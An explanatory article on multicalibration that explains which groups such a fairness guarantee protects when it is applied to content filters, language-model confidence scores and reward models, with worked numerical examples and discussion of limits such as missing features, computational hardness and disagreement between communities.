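# Choosing the groups that a multicalibration guarantee protects in AI alignment

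## What does a multicalibration guarantee promise?

Multicalibration is a standard for predictors that output probabilities. A predictor meets it when, within each group in a chosen collection, its probabilities are right on average at every score it gives. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2017 as a notion of algorithmic fairness for decisions such as lending and medical diagnosis. Researchers have since applied it to predictors inside AI systems, such as filters that hide toxic comments and scores that indicate how far to trust a chatbot's answer. The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection, so somebody has to choose them, and the choice matters most to people for whom a good overall average would hide errors.

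### Calibration, and what an average can hide

A predictor is a function that takes the information available about a case, called its features, and returns a score between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that some outcome holds. The case might be a loan applicant and the outcome repayment, or the case might be an online comment and the outcome that people find it toxic. Here x denotes the features, f(x) the score, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the outcome holds and 0 if it does not.

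A forecast of 70% for rain tomorrow is hard to fault whatever the weather does. A long run of forecasts is easier to check: of all the days with a forecast of 70%, about 70% should have been rainy. This is calibration, and Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, trace it to meteorology, where it was one of several measures of a good forecast long before anyone connected it with fairness. In symbols, with E for an average and the bar for "among cases where":

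E[ y | f(x) = v ] = v, for every score v that the predictor gives.

A hypothetical content filter estimates how likely people are to judge a comment toxic. It gives 1,000 comments a score of 0.6. Annotators, the people whose judgments serve as labels, mark 600 of them toxic, so the filter is calibrated at that score. But 200 of the comments are in one dialect, and annotators mark only 60 of those toxic, a rate of 0.3. They mark 540 of the other 800 toxic, a rate of 0.675. The score is double what it should be for the dialect and somewhat too low for the other comments, and the two errors cancel. A platform that hides every comment with a score above 0.5 would hide 140 comments in the dialect that annotators did not mark toxic.

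Real filters can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 online comments and tested it on 20,000 more. The average distance between its scores and the observed rates was 0.013, which is very good. For each of eight groups of comments that mention an identity, such as "white", "Muslim" or "female", the distance was between 0.039 and 0.144. More than nine in ten test comments mention no identity, so they dominate the overall figure. Some of the excess is probably noise, since the smallest group has only 83 comments spread over 15 bands of scores. The measure also adds up absolute gaps, so chance errors don't cancel. Noise matters less in the largest group, which has 566 comments, but the error there was still about four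 times that of comments without an identity term. Surana also tried a standard repair, which stretches or shrinks all scores by one common factor. The best factor was 1, which changes nothing, because the filter was already calibrated overall. A single factor cannot correct errors that differ from group to group.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, argues that requiring calibration only within a short list of groups, such as those defined by race or sex, is too coarse. Its example is a hypothetical disadvantaged community whose members are, on average, unlikely to repay a mortgage. If a bank's predictor gives every member that average probability, it is perfectly calibrated within the community, but the members who would have repaid get no loan. To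 protect them, the predictor must also be calibrated on the community's qualified members, a subgroup that no statute names.

In the framework of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a group can be any yes/no function c of the features, with c(x) = 1 for cases in the group and c(x) = 0 for all others. "Comments longer than 100 words" and "applicants under 30 with no missed payments" are both such functions. The collection C is a set of these functions. Its groups may overlap or contain one another, and some cases may belong to none. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have in mind functions of limited complexity, such as small decision trees, and a group is computationally identifiable if a function of the permitted kind can compute its membership.

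Two guarantees follow from this set-up. The weaker one, multiaccuracy, requires the average score in every group to match that group's average outcome, up to a tolerance α.

| E[ y − f(x) | c(x) = 1 ] | ≤ α, for every group c in C.

With α = 0.05, the average score in a group may miss the true rate by five percentage points. Multicalibration applies the same test at each score separately:

| E[ y − v | f(x) = v and c(x) = 1 ] | ≤ α, for every group c in C and every score v.

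The original definition exempts up to a share α of each group from the test, because when only a few members receive a score, there are too few cases to check it. In practice, programs also sort scores into bands, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and test each band. Some later papers multiply the error by the group's mass (its share of all cases) before comparing it with α, which allows larger errors in small groups. A stated tolerance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention the paper uses.

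The invented filter fails both multiaccuracy and multicalibration on the dialect, where its average score is 0.6 and the true rate is 0.3. A predictor can also satisfy multiaccuracy but fail multicalibration. Suppose a group has 200 members. The predictor gives 100 of them a score of 0.2, and the outcome holds for 40 of those. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.8, and the outcome holds for 60. The average score and the average outcome are both 0.5, so the predictor satisfies multiaccuracy exactly on this group. But it is off by 0.2 at each score, so it fails multicalibration for any α below 0.2. The predictor is overconfident, because its scores are further from 0.5 than the true rates of 0.4 and 0.6. A platform that hid this group's comments scored 0.8 would expect 20 of them to be harmless, but 40 would be.

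*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that multiaccuracy in general permits overconfidence within groups, and that a modestly stronger condition rules it out. The stronger condition also requires the average of f(x)·(y − f(x)) to be close to zero in every group. In the example just given, that average is −0.06. Plain multiaccuracy is attractive because it is easy to achieve. An ordinary linear regression that includes an indicator for each group satisfies it automatically on the data used to fit the regression. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) uses this fact to explain why a simple linear model can show less bias within groups than a more accurate and more flexible one. The term "multiaccuracy" spread through *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018), which showed how to audit and repair a classifier without access to its internals.

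Errors can also cancel within a single score band of a single group, and multicalibration on that group does not rule them out. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct, after multicalibrating it on question topics. For computer-security questions in the 70–80% band, the predictor looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% for answers where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The topic guarantee still held, because these two finer groups were not in the collection it covered.

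### How an algorithm enforces the guarantee

Correcting the invented filter takes two steps, assuming the 1,000 comments are all the cases there are. The first step lowers the score of the 200 dialect comments from 0.6 to their true rate, 0.3. Only the other 800 comments still score 0.6, but their true rate is 0.675, so the filter is no longer calibrated over all comments. The second step raises their score to 0.675, and the filter then passes both tests.

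| Stage | Score, dialect (200) | Score, others (800) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2400 |
| After the first correction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2220 |
| After the second correction | 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.2175 |

The last column gives the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)², which measures how far predictions lie from outcomes. Each correction lowers it by the group's mass times the square of the gap. The dialect has mass 0.2 and a gap of 0.3, so its correction lowers the error by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. The others have mass 0.8 and a gap of 0.075, so their correction lowers it by 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0045. This is because, if all the cases in a set have the score v and the outcome holds in a share u of them, their mean squared error is (v − u)² + u(1 − u). Moving the score from v to u removes the first term and leaves the second, which is the unpredictability that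 remains whatever single score the set gets.

The general algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeats this move:

1. Start from any predictor, or from the score 1/2 for every case.
2. For each group and each band of scores, compare the average score with the average outcome, and skip any slice that is too small to measure.
3. If a slice is off by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of all its members by the gap.
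4. Go back to step 2, and stop when no slice fails.

Fedorova and colleagues use a greedy version, which at each round corrects the slice with the largest product of mass and squared gap.

This procedure must end, because every correction lowers the squared error by at least some fixed amount and squared error cannot fall below zero. This holds even though groups overlap and a correction to one can spoil another, as the first correction to the filter spoiled the calibration of the whole. For multiaccuracy, if every prediction starts at 1/2, the mean squared error starts at 0.25. If the tolerance is 0.1 and every group holds at least a tenth of all cases, each correction removes at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, so there can be at most 250 corrections. For multicalibration with ten bands of scores, the algorithm must work on slices as small as a hundredth of a group, which allows up to 25,000 corrections.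 Neither bound depends on the number of groups in the collection, though having more groups lengthens the search for the next slice to correct.

This count assumes that the algorithm knows the exact averages. In practice, it estimates them from a sample of labelled cases. Each correction depends on the earlier ones, so reusing the same sample can lead the algorithm to correct for chance patterns in the data. This risk increases the number of labels it needs.

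Multicalibration does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. If the platform still hides everything scored above 0.5, the corrected filter hides all 800 comments outside the dialect, 260 of them harmless, and none of the dialect comments, 60 of which are toxic. The scores are right on average in both groups, but the error rates are very different. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with an example of forecasts for two cities. One city gets an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The other gets a 20% chance on each of ten days, and it rains on two. The mayor of the wet city might protest that its two sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than the sunny days elsewhere, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Earlier work had proved that, outside trivial cases, no predictor can be calibrated and also have balanced errors across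 groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose to strengthen calibration in their 2017 paper. A community that cares mainly about how often a filter wrongly silences its members may reasonably prefer balanced errors.

### What it costs in accuracy

Many fairness requirements make predictions worse, but the 2017 paper proves that multicalibration need not make them much worse. For any set of existing predictors and any collection of groups, there is an α-multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared error exceeds that of the best predictor in the set by less than 6α.

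The proof adds the old predictor's score bands to the collection of groups, so the cases that the old predictor scored at about 0.6, for example, form a group. Once the new predictor is calibrated on those groups as well, its squared error is lower than the old one's by at least the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores, minus a small allowance (4α plus the width of a band). Multicalibration may therefore increase the error slightly if it barely changes the scores, but it must reduce the error if it changes them a lot. The same logic applies to the filter, where lowering the dialect's score made the predictions both fairer and more accurate.

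How small "almost nothing" is depends on α. At α = 0.01 the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.06, a quarter of the invented filter's squared error, and the bound becomes negligible only at much stricter tolerances. But this is a worst case, and results in practice have mostly been better. The most direct test is in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026), which multicalibrates the confidence of a language model that guesses which of two replies a person would prefer. Across five benchmarks, the share of correct guesses rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average and fell on none. Some of that gain presumably comes from the human preference labels, which the correction uses and the raw judge does not, rather than from the groups. Fedorova and colleagues isolate the effect of groups better. When they added groups built from traits of the reasoning to a collection of topics, squared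 error on fresh data fell by a further 4.5 to 15.0%, depending on the benchmark.

Ye and Li find a trade-off between calibration and overall error when data are limited. Past a certain point, further corrections fit noise, so it is better to stop early. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* concludes that models which are calibrated from the outset tend to be fairly well multicalibrated already, while badly calibrated models benefit from post-processing. Even a model that is calibrated overall should still be checked on each group, because Surana's filter had excellent calibration overall but poor calibration on all eight identity groups.

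### Predictors in AI systems, and what their groups contain

A multicalibration guarantee can apply to any system that turns features into a probability, including content filters and reliability scores, which estimate whether a language model's answer is correct or safe. In an early example, *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso et al., 2024) applied the method to the probability that an answer is a hallucination, meaning a confident falsehood. Industry was slower to adopt multicalibration, which *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich et al., 2025) attributes partly to the need to specify groups by hand.

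Reward models need a word more. A reward model gives a numerical score to a reply, and developers use these scores to train a language model towards replies that people like. It learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, for each of which an annotator has picked the better one, as Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rejected Dialects*. The score of a single reply is not a probability, but the difference between two scores becomes one through the Bradley–Terry model, which *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes as the usual basis of reward modelling:

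P(reply A preferred to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 0.73, and the model is calibrated at that value if annotators prefer the higher-scoring reply in 73% of such pairs. Read this way, a reward model is a predictor whose outcome is a human preference, and every definition above applies to it. Researchers have begun to measure the ordinary kind of calibration for these models, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does on a public benchmark. The multicalibrated judge performs the same prediction, although nobody was training a model on its verdicts. That difference matters, because the guarantee holds for cases like those in the labelled sample, and a language model in training keeps producing new kinds of replies.

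In all these applications the cases are texts. In the original theory they were individuals, each with a record of features, and a group was a set of people. When a filter scores comments or a reward model scores replies, a group is a set of comments or replies, and any link to a set of people has to be argued separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* groups pairs of replies by which one came first, which is longer, and whether the judge's own family of models wrote either of them. Fedorova and colleagues group by topic and by traits of the reasoning. Even groups named after communities are sets of texts. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses the eight groups in the CivilComments dataset, which are based on identity terms in the comment. A comment containing the word "Muslim" may come from a Muslim, a journalist or somebody who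 hates Muslims. Calibration on those comments protects discussion of Muslims, but it protects Muslim writers only to the extent that they write about being Muslim.

Dialect is tied more closely to people than topic is, since speakers use it across topics, but it is still a property of text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, describes a 2019 study of models trained on common hate-speech datasets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, and the same held for tweets by people who identified themselves as African American. These two groups, one defined by text and the other by author, overlap only partly. Many African Americans tweet in standard English much of the time, and a guarantee for the dialect would not cover those tweets.

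Neither group includes the people who judge the replies. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on prompts and replies that they had converted by rule from standard English into the dialect they call African American Language. The models picked the better reply less often after the conversion, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. The judgments of which reply was better came with the original English pairs, so the experiment measures how reward models treat texts in the dialect but not which replies its speakers would prefer.

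The same gap affects what a calibrated score means. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scores text in African American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard English. Whether this breaches multicalibration depends on the labels. If annotators mark the dialect toxic 1.8 times as often, the model may be perfectly calibrated on it. Annotators do seem to misjudge the dialect. In the 2019 study, those who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explicitly said that their guarantee addresses bias that arises while a predictor learns from data, not bias already in the data.

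The guarantee can cover a set of readers or authors only if the predictor has features that describe them. A filter that receives only the text of a comment can compute the comment's length, what it mentions and roughly what dialect it is in. It cannot distinguish between two readers of the same comment, no matter how differently they would judge it.

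## Which groups does the guarantee leave out?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect every computationally identifiable group that is large enough to measure. A group is computationally identifiable if some function in a chosen class can pick it out from the features, so nobody has to list the groups or decide which traits are sensitive. Some groups are still left out, for different reasons, and more computing power helps with only some of these groups.

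A case that belongs to no group in the collection keeps its initial score. Fedorova and colleagues give a toy example with three equally common cases, which have true rates of 1, 0 and 0.6 and initial scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The only group contains the first two cases, so the algorithm corrects their scores but leaves the third at 0.2. A group outside the collection may still benefit, but it has no guarantee. In their experiments, correcting for traits of a model's reasoning also improved calibration across question topics, although the correction did not use the topics.

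### How rich can the collection be?

A small class might contain only groups defined by four yes/no conditions that must all hold (a conjunction of four attributes), such as "under 30, self-employed, living in a city and with no missed payments". If a bank records 20 yes/no attributes, there are 4,845 ways to choose four of them and 16 combinations of yes and no for each choice, which makes 77,520 groups. The widest class that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss is all polynomial-size circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations (and, or, not), and polynomial size means the number of operations grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This class covers roughly every test that a computer can run in a reasonable time, so the guarantee would protect every group that anybody could efficiently recognise from the features.

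A guarantee that covered every possible group would also cover groups of one. Calibration on a group that contains only the case x requires f(x) to match the true probability of the outcome given x's features. A predictor that does this for every case is perfect, in the sense that no other predictor with the same features could have a lower squared error.

No realistic sample of labels can support a guarantee for every possible group. If a comment appears once in the data and one annotator marks it toxic, we can't tell from that label whether 60% or 90% of annotators would have agreed. The number of labels that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, which makes large collections of groups practical. For the 77,520 conjunctions of four attributes, the natural logarithm is about 11. But the same 20 attributes allow 1,048,576 different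 profiles, which can form 2^1,048,576 sets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 727,000. Moving from conjunctions of four attributes to all possible sets would therefore multiply this bound on the labels by roughly 65,000.

### Membership that the features do not reveal

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) considers two patients with identical chest X-rays, only one of whom has a collapsed lung. A physician who has examined both may know which one does. A predictor is a function of its input, so one that receives only the X-ray must give both patients the same score. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) calls such patients "observationally indistinguishable".

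A richer class of functions does not help when the features cannot identify the group that needs protection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this in their mortgage example. If the only attribute on file is membership of the disadvantaged community, no function of the features can pick out the qualified members they wanted to protect. The best any predictor can do is then to give the whole community a single low score, which satisfies multicalibration even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. They write that in such cases the data may be too poor for the guarantee to mean much. They also measure accuracy against the true probability given the information the algorithm receives, so an error that only better information would expose does not count.

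Alur and colleagues devised a way to look for such gaps. They use a multicalibration algorithm to sort patients into sets within which every model in a chosen class is nearly uncorrelated with the outcome. Then they check whether physicians' judgments still predict the outcome inside each set. In their X-ray task, human judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, even though the physicians were no better than the algorithms on average. The physicians may have known something that the image does not contain, or applied a rule to the image that no model in the class can express.

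### Membership that the class cannot express

A group can be easy to compute from the features and still fall outside a narrow class of groups. For example, a hypothetical filter gives each of 400 comments a score of 0.5. Annotators tend to read an insult with a laughing emoji as banter between friends, and a laughing emoji without an insult as mockery.

| Comments | Number | Toxic, according to annotators | Score |
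|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, no emoji | 100 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Insult and emoji | 100 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Emoji, no insult | 100 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 100 | 20 | 0.5 |

Suppose the class allows one condition per group. The collection then has four groups: comments with an insult, without an insult, with an emoji and without an emoji. Each group has 200 comments, of which 100 are toxic, so the filter is perfectly multicalibrated. But it scores the banter at 0.5, though its true rate is 0.2. Allowing two conditions per group would add all four rows of the table to the collection, and the algorithm would correct their scores.

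*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example for a different standard of fairness, equal rates of acceptance. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts men, women, black people and white people at the same rate of 50%, but it rejects every black woman.

The same thing can happen with larger classes. Suppose each case has five yes/no attributes, each an independent coin toss. The outcome holds for 80% of cases with an even number of attributes present and for 20% of cases with an odd number. When any four attributes are fixed, the fifth is still equally likely to be present or absent, so the rate in every conjunction of four attributes is exactly 0.5. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated on all those groups, but it is off by 0.3 from the true rate for every combination of the five attributes.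 The group it underrates, cases with an even number of attributes present, is easy to identify by counting.

Errors in real data seldom cancel so exactly, but the example shows that the guarantee depends on which functions are in the class. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, note that multiaccuracy is equivalent to an older notion from complexity theory, under which no function in the class can distinguish the predictor from the truth, though a function outside the class may do so easily. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, constructed a predictor that is exactly multiaccurate but whose scores contain no information about the outcome, even though a function in the class guesses the outcome correctly in 75% of cases. Also requiring calibration over the whole population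 rules this out.

Language models make it much easier to widen the class of groups for text. Fedorova and colleagues formed their groups by having a language model answer diagnostic questions about each piece of written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. In principle, any yes/no question that a model answers consistently can define a group, so the class can include almost any group of texts that a person can recognise. This method can't identify groups of people whom the text does not reveal.

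### Groups that only the outcome reveals

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used rain forecasts for two cities to defend unequal error rates, and the same example shows why some groups should stay out of the collection. On the two sunny days that the mayor of the wet city complained about, the average forecast was an 80% chance of rain, which is a large error. But nothing known when the forecasts were made could determine which days would turn out sunny. If the collection included groups defined by the outcome, forecasts would have to be 100% on every rainy day and 0% on every sunny day to satisfy the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues similarly observe that any classifier is unfair to the people it misclassifies if those people count as a group.

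Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who inspects the results and finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have neglected their potential, or they may have been lucky. The researchers therefore hold the predictor responsible only for sets that somebody could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. Someone with a complaint has to describe the group that the predictor got wrong. If both sunny days were Tuesdays, the mayor can propose "Tuesdays in the wet city" as a group and check the forecasts for later Tuesdays, where the pattern will disappear if it was luck.

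A content filter raises the same issue when users complain that it hid their harmless comments. "People whose harmless comments the filter hid" is defined by the outcome, so the existence of such people doesn't violate multicalibration. But if many of the comments are in one dialect, or quote abuse to criticise it, those features do define a group, and the filter may well overestimate how likely its comments are to be harmful.

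Whether an error looks like bad luck or neglect also depends on the features available to the predictor. A forecaster can't single out the sunny days a year ahead, but can use satellite images the evening before. A predictor with few features will therefore make many errors that look like bad luck.

### Why is a rich collection hard to search?

The simplest way to find a group on which the predictor is wrong is to check every group in turn, which takes time proportional to the number of groups. A modern computer can check 77,520 groups quickly. But with 100 attributes and conjunctions of any length, each attribute may be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3^100 groups, or about 5 × 10^47. The main obstacle is then the time the search takes rather than the supply of labels, because the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

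A faster search has to find a violated group without listing them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. Write each group as a function c that is +1 for members and −1 for everybody else, and give each case a label z between −1 and 1. A weak agnostic learner is an algorithm with the following property, for two thresholds ρ ≥ τ > 0:

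if E[ c(x)·z ] > ρ for some c in the class, it returns a function h with E[ h(x)·z ] > τ.

If some group is noticeably correlated with the labels, the learner must find a function h that is also correlated with them, though perhaps more weakly. The function h need not belong to the class. The learning is called "agnostic" because it does not assume that the labels follow a rule in the class.

A multicalibration algorithm can use such a learner by giving it the predictor's errors as labels. The invented filter scored every comment at 0.6, so its error f(x) − y averages 0.3 on the dialect, a fifth of the comments, and −0.075 on the rest. If c is +1 for the dialect and −1 otherwise, its correlation with the errors is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.12. A learner with ρ = 0.1 must therefore return some h correlated with the errors. Lowering the scores slightly where h is positive and raising them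 slightly where it is negative reduces the squared error, and the algorithm can repeat this until the learner finds no such h.

Conversely, any fast method for multicalibration is also a fast method for weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists believe to be very hard in general. If some group is correlated with a set of labels, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the class must give scores that reflect this, so the rule "guess yes if the score is above 1/2" is correlated with the labels too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must in the worst case grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. The theorem does not specify the power, but even a running time of √(5 × 10^47) steps would be infeasible.

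Multiaccuracy takes less computation than multicalibration. Casacuberta, Gopalan and their co-authors give bounds on the number of calls to the learner, and when the tolerance and the correlation that the learner achieves are both 0.1, these are on the order of 100 for multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration. They recommend combining multiaccuracy on every group with calibration on the population as a whole, which takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone. Somebody choosing a collection could then include more groups for the same computing time, but each group would get a weaker guarantee, since its scores could still be overconfident.

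### What heuristics can and cannot certify

These results concern the worst case, and practitioners routinely solve learning problems that are hard in the worst case, using methods that have no general guarantee. Kearns and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for equal acceptance rates and equal false positive rates, where auditing is hard in the worst case even for groups defined by conjunctions of attributes. They also stress that if an ordinary learning method works on a particular dataset, it can find the violated groups in that dataset. They trained classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, using simple regression to search for violated groups, and approximately equalised false positive rates across the very large class of groups that a weighted sum of the attributes can define.

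The method of Tax and colleagues takes a similar approach to multicalibration at large scale. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country, instead of defining groups such as "adults in the US". The program searches for combinations of their values where the scores are wrong. This saves much of the work of defining groups, but the choice of features still determines which groups the program can find.

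A heuristic search can miss violated groups, so finding none doesn't show that none exist, although anyone can check a group it does find on fresh data. Ye and Li make this precise for boosting, which builds a predictor out of many small corrections. If boosting could run forever, no error that the corrections can jointly express would remain. When it stops after finitely many steps, the predictor is multicalibrated over some class of groups, but that class may not include every group the user intended. A developer who reports multicalibration "for all groups defined by age and country" has usually aimed for that guarantee without establishing it.

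Checking somebody else's predictor can be harder still. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, assumes a routine that quickly finds the group that best fits any weighted set of cases. With that routine, learning a multicalibrated predictor is efficient. But a common measure of a given predictor's error adds up a group's errors across all scores, and for some classes of groups, estimating it is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm is known or expected. Estimating it is hard because the errors may be positive at some scores and negative at others, and the search has to consider every combination of signs. For a predictor with 20 different scores, that takes about a million calls to the routine.

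Okoroafor also shows how regulators and other outside auditors can avoid this. They can estimate a stricter measure called swap error, which uses the worst group at each score separately and takes only 40 calls to the routine for the same predictor. Swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if it is low, the ordinary error is low too, but a high swap error doesn't show whether the ordinary error is high. The quality of the estimate also depends on the routine, which for a rich class will usually be a heuristic again.

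### Two people who send the same prompt

For language models, missing features are probably the most serious of these limits. Fedorova and colleagues use as features the prompt with its context, the model's written reasoning and its response. Two people who send the same prompt and get the same response therefore count as the same case, whoever they are.

Suppose 100 people from each of two communities compare the same two replies to the same prompt. In the first community 90 prefer reply A, and in the second 10 do. A predictor that receives only the text has to give a single probability. A prediction of 0.5 is calibrated over all 200 people but is wrong by 0.4 for each community. A richer class of functions or a faster search can't change this, because the text is the same for both communities. Sometimes the prompt contains a clue to the person's community, such as a dialect or a reference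 to a religious holiday, but many prompts are short and contain none.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models this kind of disagreement by giving each type of person a separate reward function, so the probability of preferring reply A depends on who is choosing as well as on the text. It then examines whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices. If so, a record of past choices would be a feature that distinguishes people whose prompts are the same.

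Other account data, such as location, language settings or earlier conversations, could help separate the two communities, but only imperfectly. If 80 people in the first community and 20 in the second use a certain language setting, then 74 of the 100 people with that setting prefer reply A, as do 26 of the 100 without it. Scores of 0.74 for people with the setting and 0.26 for people without it are calibrated for both sets of people, and they are closer to the truth than 0.5 for most people. But the 20 members of the first community who don't use the setting get 0.26 instead of 0.5, even though 90% of their community prefers reply A. If these 20 people share their community's preferences, the extra feature makes the predictions for them worse.

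Collecting account data also raises privacy concerns. A developer would need the data from annotators as well as users, because a predictor can learn how a feature relates to preferences only from labelled cases that include the feature. Data detailed enough to distinguish members of a religious or political minority from other users would also let the company, or anyone else who obtained it, identify those members. Some of the people who would benefit most from a separate guarantee may therefore have good reasons to withhold their data. Those who did would stay in the pooled group, along with new users and anyone who uses the service without an account.

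## What happens when groups disagree about the right answer?

A mortgage applicant either repays or defaults, and everyone can check the result in the same record. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore assume that each individual has one true probability, and point out that a predictor that gives each individual that probability is multicalibrated on every collection of groups. Groups may compete for labels or computing time, but they never need different scores for the same applicant.

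Whether one reply is better than another can depend on who judges it. Suppose a user asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home, and one reply stresses family duty while the other stresses the user's own health. People with different values may consistently disagree about which is better without either side being wrong. A value community is a group of people whose shared values lead them to judge the same output alike, whether or not they share a demographic trait.

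Reward models usually cannot represent disagreement between groups. The standard model gives each reply a hidden reward that depends only on the prompt and the reply, not on the annotator (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Developers fit this single reward to the pooled preferences of many annotators, a practice that *PEBS* (2026) traces through the main methods of the field.

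### One pair of replies, two communities

Suppose community P makes up 60% of users and community Q the other 40%. For one pair of replies, 90% of P and 20% of Q prefer the first. The share of all users who prefer it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A score of 0.62 is 0.28 too low for P and 0.42 too high for Q.

The two communities' true rates are 0.7 apart, so no single score is right for both. The two errors add up to at least 0.7, which means at least one community gets an error of 0.35 or more. The table compares three compromises. The last two columns show each error multiplied by the community's mass, as in some definitions of multicalibration.

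| Score | Error for P | Error for Q | Weighted error, P | Weighted error, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.210 | 0.140 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.120 |

Each of these scores is the best possible by some reasonable measure. A score of 0.55 minimises the larger of the two errors, and 0.62 minimises the larger weighted error. A score of 0.50 minimises the worse community's mean squared error, which is 0.25 for both. P's error is a squared gap of 0.16 plus an unavoidable 0.09, because 10% of its members disagree with the rest. Q's is a squared gap of 0.09 plus an unavoidable 0.16. Because P's judgments are more predictable, the score can be further off for P under this criterion.

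*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) studies predictors that serve several populations at once and minimise the worst loss among them. It proves that even the best such predictor can have unequal calibration errors across the populations, so a better algorithm cannot remove the inequality.

A reward model fitted to the pooled judgments would score the first reply about 0.5 points above the second. A model fitted to P alone would score the first reply 2.2 points higher than the second, and one fitted to Q alone would score it 1.4 points lower. A language model trained on the pooled reward learns to favour the first reply for everybody, although 80% of Q prefer the second. Reward models also seem to follow human ratings less closely where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one reward model's rank correlation with human scores was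 0.25 over 500 items but 0.11 over the 65% with the most disagreement. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the average ratings of disputed items are probably closer together and so harder to rank.

### Why an ordinary audit finds nothing

An audit that groups cases only by their text cannot detect this conflict. Every group that contains this pair of replies contains both communities' judgments of it, so a score of 0.62 is exactly right for the pair and adds no error to any group.

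Recording who made each judgment doesn't always expose the problem. Suppose two equally large communities, P and Q, judge two pairs of replies. On the first pair, 90% of P and 20% of Q prefer the first reply. On the second pair, 20% of P and 90% of Q do. A predictor that scores both pairs 0.55 is perfectly multicalibrated on P and on Q, because each community's average rate over the two pairs is 0.55. But its score is off by 0.35 for each community on each pair. These errors show up only if the collection includes groups defined by both membership and content, such as "P's judgments of replies about family duty".

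Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, examined a dataset in which men and women marked texts as ironic or not. Men and women called nearly the same share of texts ironic (32.3% and 30.4%), but the majority of men disagreed with the majority of women on 26% of the texts. Some of these disagreements are probably due to chance, since one or two votes can decide the majority in a small panel.

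### Agnostic multicalibration

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, extended the definition to cover groups that the predictor cannot see. They note that ordinary multicalibration assumes a predictor may vary its scores freely with group membership, which is often impractical when the groups are protected demographics. In their version, the data record membership separately from the features x, and the predictor f receives only x. They call this agnostic multicalibration, because it does not assume that one predictor can be right for every group. The condition is

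| E[ (f(x) − y) · 1(f(x) = v and the case belongs to S) ] | ≤ α + B, for every group S and every score v.

The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so this definition weights errors by mass. The new term B is a baseline that allows for error no predictor of this kind could avoid.

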